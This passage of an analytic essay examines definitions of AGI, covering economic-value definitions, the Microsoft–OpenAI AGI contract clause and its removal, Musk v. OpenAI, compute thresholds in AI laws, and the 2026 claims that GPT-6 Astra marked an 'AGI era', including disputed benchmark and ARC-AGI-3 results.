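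This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a term without a fixed referent is meaningless. But the Empire State Building lost its title only because people built something taller, while the farming machines lose theirs because their own success makes food cheap. They are more like "the best restaurant that nobody has heard of". That phrase makes sense, but when a newspaper gives a restaurant the title, people hear of the restaurant and the title no longer applies.

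A description of this kind is a poor milestone. If someone forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030, then under the current-value reading a system could qualify that year and no longer qualify by 2035, even with every machine still running. Counting only the first day on which a system qualifies would avoid this problem, but it would also count the farming machines as AGI, because they qualified before the price of food fell.

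### Waiting for the economy to adjust

ParrotRobot's own proposal excludes the farming machines. A system would count as AGI only if it could still do more than half of the economically valuable work after the economy had adjusted to it. The farming machines end up doing 6% of that work, so they don't qualify. Real farm machinery doesn't qualify either, although more than half of England's people once worked in agriculture.

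Deciding when to measure an AI system's economic value is difficult. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and if an AI system improved every few months, businesses would start adjusting to each new version long before they had finished adjusting to the last.

ParrotRobot also expected that, under this definition, more than half of national income would go to AI and far less than half to labour. But the share of income that goes to AI is a poor guide to its ability. AI could do every job and still fail a test based on income if landowners received 60% of all income, the owners of AI 30% and workers 10%.

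Robo described an AI that does all remote work while people still earn money from manual work. The AI's work is so cheap that it makes up only a small share of the total value. ParrotRobot replied that people in that world would not say they had AGI, since it would be obvious that AI could not yet do most of what they did. People in that world might well disagree among themselves. By METR's definition, which covers only non-physical work, they would have had AGI since the AI reached expert level at the vast majority of desk jobs.

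### Machines that learn the new work

Farm workers replaced by tractors could move to jobs such as bookkeeping, which a tractor cannot learn. If a machine could learn any new job as well as a person can, people would gain nothing by moving to other work, and the machine would still qualify as AGI as the economy changed.

Togelius answers that no technology could be better than people at "whatever work we came up with specifically in response to this technology". He has a point, because people move into work that machines do badly. New jobs are therefore not a random sample of possible jobs, and a machine with fixed abilities, such as Ledger, will tend to do worse at new work than at old work, however many abilities it has.

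The answer is much weaker if the machine can learn. Suppose people need six months to learn a new occupation and the machine needs a week. People would be better at the job for a few days at most. Togelius's historical evidence comes from machines that could not retrain themselves, so it can't show that every future machine will have the same limitation.

Some writers on AI think economists make a similar mistake. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the essay's author argues that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new", and elsewhere there compares a growing number of AGIs to a growing human population. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* considers machines that do everything people can do, but better and for $0.10 an hour. Moving to a new occupation would not protect workers from such machines for long. Describing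 these machines, as both essays do, does not show that anyone can build them, but Togelius needs to show that nobody ever will.

The reply changes the definition. The Charter's wording doesn't require a system to learn anything, and Ledger could meet it in a year when the valuable work happened to suit its abilities. If the machine must keep up with whatever people do next, whether it qualifies depends mostly on its ability to learn, and the definition comes close to ARC Prize's. Economic value then mainly selects the tasks for the test.

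### Work that people want a person to do

Even a machine that can learn anything is not a human being, and people sometimes pay for work because a human being does it. Susskind gives the example of chess in *What will remain for people to do*. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional chess would survive if people thought the best player in the world was a machine. He hoped a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone, but people now seem to add nothing to such a team. Chess is still extremely popular because spectators want to watch people play.

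Whether a chess computer outperforms a grandmaster at valuable work depends on how we describe the work. The computer is far better at finding good moves, but it cannot give the public a contest between human minds. Susskind distinguishes preferences of this kind, such as wanting to watch human players, from moral reasons for wanting a person, which apply to tasks that call for moral judgement. Sentencing a criminal is a plausible example of such a task.

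If work of this kind grew to more than half of all valuable work, even a machine that could learn every other job would fail the current-value reading, and no improvement to the machine would change that. The reply about learning does not cover this case.

Imas expects such work to grow. He predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more in a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what they are buying. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued human-made prints 44% more when there was a single copy, but AI-generated prints only 21% more. Imas also notes that Starbucks has reversed some of its automation and is hiring more baristas. This is weaker evidence, because the company's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, which don't require baristas.

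Trammell shows with a simple formula how far this process could go. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of work that only a human can provide, such as live performance. Machine-made goods can give up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, so this person doesn't care especially about human work. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit gives, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work depends on K:

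- With 1 unit of machine-made goods, it is 9%.
- With 5 units, it is 52%.
- With 10 units, it is 99%.

The machines have the same abilities in all three cases and differ only in how much they produce. They do 91% of the valuable work in the first case and 1% in the last. On the current-value reading, they would stop being AGI because they produced too much.

Trammell does not expect this to happen. Things other than human work could stay scarce, such as natural beaches and newly invented products. People and governments might also keep spending to outdo one another in contests such as lawsuits and wars. Time is limited too, and people who spend an evening at a human concert give up machine-made entertainment that may be much better. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet people today spend almost none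 of their money on them despite being hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. The likely reason is that inventors keep coming up with other things to buy. All spending on arts, entertainment and recreation makes up only 1.1% of the US economy.

Imas has in mind a broader category that includes teaching, nursing and therapy. But people value nurses partly for giving the right medicine, and a machine might do that better. It is therefore uncertain whether work that only a human can do will ever make up most of the economy. The formula shows that it could, even if people only mildly prefer human work.

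A tester can remove this preference by hiding who did the work, as GDPval does. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann that does the same for whole jobs. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say "transformative AI" exists once AI can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. The test could work for a remote translator but hardly for a waiter. The weights also need a date, because the pay for a job can collapse once machines can do it.

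### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that people could still earn wages after the arrival of AGI even if machines could do all the valuable work. In his economic model, AGI is the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power. He includes physical work, since computers can control machinery, and assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch.

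Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is valuable but which the economy can keep growing without more of. His possible examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and feeding people. Supplementary work may include arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He proves that, as computing power grows without limit, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left to people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

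People earn wages in this model because their work saves computing power that has other uses. If it takes 50 units of computing power to replace an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $2 worth of something else, the accountant's work is worth $100 an hour. In supplementary work that nobody automates, people earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise the work would be automated.

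Labour's share of income still falls towards zero. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is essential for growth, human workers are equivalent to a fixed amount of computing power. If that amount is 100 units and computers supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 9,900, workers receive 1%. Their wages need not have fallen, because the economy has grown.

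The machines' share of income in this model rises with the amount of computing power, while in Trammell's formula it falls as machine-made goods become more plentiful. The machines' abilities do not change in either case, so equally capable machines could pass or fail a test based on income share.

A program might be able to do any job in the world and still do almost none of the world's work, because computing power is limited. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If the program needed as much computing power as a brain, those computers could run it in place of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Susskind also distinguishes ability from use, with the example of laundry robots that can fold clothes more productively than a person but cost too much for most people to use.

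The model does not settle the dispute over new work, however, because Restrepo assumes that computers can learn to do everything in a fixed set of "all forms of productive work". If the set includes jobs that nobody has invented yet, he is assuming that machines will be able to do those too, which Togelius denies. If some jobs need a human being no matter how much computing power is available, AGI in Restrepo's sense is impossible. The Charter's "most" allows for some such jobs, as long as they make up less than half of the work.

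### Which definitions have the problem

The argument shows that a definition based on current prices has no fixed referent if it does not require learning, because a machine can lose its status by making its own work cheap. Togelius's stronger claim, that no machine could ever qualify, depends on people always finding enough work that machines cannot learn. Nobody has shown that they will. The most plausible source of such work is jobs that require a human being. A definition avoids this difficulty if it considers only the results of work and requires the machine to learn new work as it appears, but then prices have little to do with what makes the machine general.

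Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine avoids nearly all of these problems. It covers all intellectual activities, including learning new ones, so there is no need to add up shares of them or weight them by price, and an activity still counts after it becomes cheap. Activities that only a human can perform, such as the childhood memoir, remain a difficulty whatever their price. Good priced the machine separately from defining it, so each copy would still be ultraintelligent even if cheap copying reduced the price to a few pounds.

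## AGI in contracts and law

From July 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the test for AGI several times, changed who would apply it, and eventually dropped it.

### The 2019 agreement

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

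The contract, which became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit, set a different standard. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it uses the Charter's wording about "most economically valuable work" but changes "systems" to "a system". The singular makes it harder to argue that a collection of narrow programs would count. A machine that did most of the world's paid work but composed music poorly could be AGI under the contract and still fall short of the announcement's standard.

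OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, so it had reason to be careful about making the declaration. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, so it could also hold something back without calling it AGI.

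Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about the clause giving up rights to AGI, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became a serious risk once ChatGPT had made OpenAI's technology central to Microsoft's products.

### A threshold of $100 billion

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report of this by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to The Decoder's summary, the profit test supplemented wording like the Charter's, so a system would have to pass both tests.

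The figure came from OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first group. If the same investors had put in twice as much money on the same terms, the threshold would have doubled without any change in what people meant by intelligence. The threshold may also have been due to rise. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025. After five increases it would be about $229 billion. If the AGI threshold rose with the amount investors were entitled to, a system that qualified one year might not have qualified a few years later.

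A profit threshold appeals to lawyers because accountants can measure profit and auditors can check it without a theory of the mind. But profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity as well as on what a system can do. A system that makes a profit of $10 billion a year would reach a total of $100 billion in ten years. If a rival gave away an equally good system and the first one's profit fell to $1 billion a year, it would need a hundred years, even though it was just as capable. High profits don't require general intelligence either. Apple makes around $100 billion a year, largely by selling phones.

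The threshold was also imprecise, because "ability to generate" refers to future profits, which someone would have had to forecast. The published reports give no period for the forecast, and almost any profitable product can earn $100 billion if it stays on sale long enough. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI itself must create the profit or whether income from the product is enough. If income is enough, they suggest, the threshold amounts to a time limit on Microsoft's benefits.

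The clause made good commercial sense, because investors who were about to lose their rights to the technology would want to know that it could first earn enough to pay them everything they were owed. It could have given them that assurance without mentioning AGI. The choice of measure is also somewhat ironic, since OpenAI warned investors in its 2018 term sheet, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

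The new condition favoured Microsoft. OpenAI's board apparently still had the power to declare AGI, but it now needed financial figures that Microsoft could dispute. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, so an early declaration may already have mattered less than people assumed. That is hard to reconcile with another report in The Information, which describes the board's power to cut Microsoft off as a real risk.

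### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. Court documents described by GeekWire show that Microsoft had approval rights over major decisions, and a Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered the conversion. Microsoft could therefore ask for changes to the AGI clause in return for its consent.

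Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" had to verify the declaration. Several things depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20%.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
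- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other developers, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer withhold its best technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI. A large sum still depended on when the panel reached its verdict. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a one-year delay would be worth about $10 billion to Microsoft.

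OpenAI generally gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft had one reason to want an early declaration. It was now free to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI. In the published summary, the thresholds depended on OpenAI's declaration, while the revenue share depended on the panel's verification. If the panel rejected a declaration, Microsoft might therefore have been free of the thresholds while OpenAI still had to pay the revenue share.

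Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work and what definition it would use. Independent experts can correct for a company's self-interest, but they can't remove an ambiguity. Unless the contract specified what to count, three honest experts could agree on every fact about the machine in the imaginary town of office and factory workers and still split two to one on whether it does "most" of the work.

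The heads of both companies had expressed doubts about the idea of AGI. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was dismissive in February 2025 about claiming an AGI milestone, and that Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, two months before the new agreement.

### From a milestone to a date

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved "remains the same". OpenAI would still declare AGI, the panel would still check the declaration, and each side had the same interests as in October. The statement did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies meant the Charter's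 wording, the profit test, both or something else. The 2019 contract was released later, but it did not settle this because it doesn't show what the newer agreements contained.

The arrangement lasted two more months. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman has since said that the term "AGI" no longer has contractual force.

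Under these terms nobody has to decide whether AGI exists, and declaring it early or late would not bring either company a payment or end its licence. In *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, Siegler explains that OpenAI became free to offer its models on Amazon's cloud, while Microsoft got rid of a clause that had given OpenAI power over it. Siegler could not tell whether the companies thought AGI would not arrive by 2032 or thought it no longer mattered to the business. The change is compatible with either view, because the companies could agree on a date without agreeing about AGI.

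Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that an opaque agreement and huge sums of money made a contractual dispute almost inevitable, but the companies removed what would have caused it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, in the same week as the April announcement. Musk had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and wanted the defendants to hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

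AGI was part of the case because OpenAI's articles of incorporation, one of the exhibits, give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Musk also testified that the founders had discussed a profit-making arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Such an arrangement needs a definition of AGI to determine when that arm should close.

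In a 2024 filing that Fletcher and Khan cite, Musk's lawyers claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Musk could have argued that Microsoft had no right to those models, because its licence excluded AGI. A low standard for AGI therefore suited Musk, while OpenAI and Microsoft needed a higher one. Yet in its own pleading, OpenAI (2025) described AGI only as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning economic value or the number of tasks. Taken literally, this would include the chess computer Deep Blue. But the phrase summarised OpenAI's mission in an opening paragraph, so it is weak evidence of what the company thought AGI was.

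The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the trial away from such questions. She told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to The Information. In her view, the issue was whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". It did not depend on any definition of AGI, although Fletcher and Khan describe such definitions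 as the basis for court rulings in the dispute.

The definition of AGI might not have mattered much even if Musk had sued in time. A charity that promises to develop AGI for everyone's benefit can break that promise years before AGI exists, for example by handing its assets to investors. Only the argument that GPT-4 was already AGI would have required a court to decide what the term meant.

### Computing power and capabilities in statutes

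Legislators have the same problem as the two companies, but they can't revise a law as often as companies can renegotiate a contract. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and has no legal category for AGI. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't compare the model with any group of people, so the models behind many ordinary chatbots qualify.

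The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

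These laws also refer to specific capabilities. California's largest developers must assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For a law about weapons, a specific capability is a better trigger than general intelligence, because a model could give this help while lacking many other human abilities, and a machine with the full range of human abilities might refuse to give it.

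The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence". Such a system can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, at least match human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. This standard of performance is far below Bostrom's, which requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. By many definitions, a machine that matched people in most domains would only be AGI. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, rather than its definition of superintelligence, to decide which developers must submit their systems for testing.

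Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. Training methods also improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take only 10²⁵ a little over three years later, and would no longer cross California's threshold. But a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and count them afterwards, which is presumably why OpenAI and Microsoft chose computing power thresholds in 2025 for Microsoft's own AGI work.

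### What a legal definition needs

A judge who has to decide whether a payment is due cannot leave hard cases open, as a researcher can. The contract or statute therefore has to specify who decides, on what evidence and as of what date, and which side wins if the evidence is unclear. The 2019 agreement named a decision-maker, but one with a financial interest in the answer. The 2025 panel was an improvement in this respect, though the published terms did not explain how its members should judge a doubtful case.

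People also behave differently when money depends on a definition. A company that would lose billions if a panel verified AGI has a reason to release a weaker model or describe a strong one modestly. Fletcher and Khan warn that a contractual threshold may reward companies for delay and ambiguity. A researcher's definition can come under the same pressure if companies use it for publicity, but revising it doesn't cause anyone to lose a licence.

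A law meant to prevent a dangerous machine also needs a test that can be applied before the machine exists. A limit on computing power meets this need because inspectors can check it while a data centre is still being built. But computing power is a poor guide to what a machine will be able to do, so the limit covers some safe machines and misses some dangerous ones. It also goes out of date quickly, so California's law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

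## Passed tests and the arrival claims of September 2026

The test for AGI has changed outside contracts too. Many of AI's supporters complain that critics demand a new test of intelligence whenever a machine passes the old one. People call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

Tesler's remark would make intelligent machines impossible if it were a definition, since a task would stop counting as intelligent as soon as a machine could do it. It is more plausible as a description of how people behave. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

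### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and he imagined it getting bored with chess and asking to discuss poetry instead.

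Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could not hold a conversation. Scientific American reports that chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after the match.

Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's method, so many people thought a winning program would need something like human intuition. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players between 2015 and 2017. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves, which is arguably a kind of intuition, but only about Go. Later Go programs still had strange weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, which normally beats the best human players. He slowly surrounded its stones, a tactic that researchers had found by computer and that a decent human player would have noticed.

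### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. The judge may ask about any subject, so the game seemed to require broad knowledge and reasoning. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

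OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version of this test in 2025, in an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. After five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and a real person, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Scientific American notes that the result "barely made the news".

Part of the reason may be that people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years by then. But the experiment showed how much a judge's verdict depends on style. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements into questions. Judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, 21% of the time. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, but gave GPT-4o no such instruction. A test on which ELIZA does about as well as GPT-4o is not a good measure of general intelligence, at least when the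 conversations are so short.

### Prejudice or discovery?

According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to protect their own uniqueness. When a machine gains an ability that had seemed uniquely human, they decide the ability was only mechanical.

The other explanation is that people learned something about the task from each success. A person who plays chess at Kasparov's level can also hold a conversation, learn draughts and plan a journey, so people naturally assumed that a machine would need the same general ability. Hofstadter's own 1979 prediction relied on this assumption. Deep Blue proved the prediction wrong, and anyone who still treated victory at chess as proof of general intelligence would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

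A system can do well on a professional exam and still lack a basic human ability. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, although it could not store new memories.

This makes the suggestion about 1995 less convincing. People in 1995 would have judged the machine mainly by its conversation, because every good conversationalist they had met also had a memory and some common sense. They might have changed their minds after working with it for a month.

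Prejudice probably plays a part too. Critics may show it when they dismiss a success but cannname an ability the machine lacks, or when they set a standard few people could meet. Scientific American jokes that machines now have to write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". But a critic's motive doesn't settle whether the criticism is correct. Someone who badly wants people to be special can still be right that chess does not require general intelligence.

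### Lowering the line

Some companies have made the standard for AGI easier to meet. In 2019 OpenAI described AGI as a system with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. In 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI "almost this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

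Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. At the time he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). That definition requires only one achievement, which could come from a lucky product. Some computer scientists suspect that companies like the term "AGI" because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim great progress towards it, according to Fortune (2026).

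The consultancy Forrester lowered the standard more openly. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that in August 2025 the firm defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. The firm also described four stages of AGI, the first of which, "competent AGI", works "within a specific domain under close supervision". Such a system is neither autonomous nor general, so it does not meet Forrester's definition. To its credit, the firm published these criteria a year before it applied them.

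### Welcome to the AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman, who closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

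Brockman's claim about an era is hard to test. He told Stratechery that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, so no result for Astra alone could prove him wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the claim to saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, something that became clear only in retrospect. The comparison is reasonable, but when the first smartphone went on sale, people could already check that it was a smartphone.

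But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", his third such announcement by Roytburg's count. He did not mention the $1 billion company in the post, but he did point out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he also called for getting 400,000 of them online, and suggests that he was trying to sell them. That possible motive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make him wrong.

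Astra had not built a $1 billion company either. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea would remain "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, created such a business. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, describes a much smaller business, a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses are not evidence about Astra.

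### What Astra could do

The AGI Society, which runs the conference series that Ben Goertzel helped to start, responded a week after the release with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), dated 10 September. The paper notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

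The society had nothing new to report for several of the older tests. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, it lists evidence from earlier GPT models. Relying on earlier models is risky for the Turing test because a more capable model is not always better at passing for a person. GPT-4o, for example, did no better than ELIZA.

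The table gives GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores from OpenAI's launch announcement, along with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 where OpenAI listed them.

| Benchmark | Area | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | – |
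| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. For example, OpenAI lowered Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78%, then settled on 83%. Astra leads in mathematics whichever of these figures is used.

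These scores show that Astra improved on Sol, sometimes by a lot, but not how it compares with people. Hardly anyone could score 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, though it looks poor, would put it ahead of professionals if they scored 35% under the same conditions, and far behind if they scored 95%. Applying a definition based on outperforming people requires the professionals' actual score, which is missing.

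Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI also published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems did. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI's models could do in September 2026 and of Astra's skill at formalising mathematics, but it does not show that Astra could have solved the problem.

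### The ARC-AGI-3 result

Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra disproved ARC Prize's prediction, made before the games were released, that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines because an AI might need many more moves than a person even when it solved a game. With the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It invented a compact notation to track objects, rules and plans, and in a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game.

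The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the more helpful harness, 34 points above its best score of 62.7% in the standard one.

Many reports compared Astra's best score in the more helpful harness, 99.9%, to Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison too. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score roughly 30% in the more helpful harness, in a passage that the forum user intenex quotes. Astra's improvement over Sol is large in either harness.

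TNW reports that Nvidia built a software harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older model, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Anyone who regards a score of 99.9% as proof of AGI would therefore also have to count Opus 5 combined with Nvidia's harness as AGI.

ARC Prize did not accept that conclusion for any model. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The next version of the test may cover open-ended innovation.

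ARC Prize had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this may only look like the AI effect. Its definition requires a machine to acquire any skill that a person can, and the games cover only some of those skills. ARC Prize has not said which score, on which test, would be enough.

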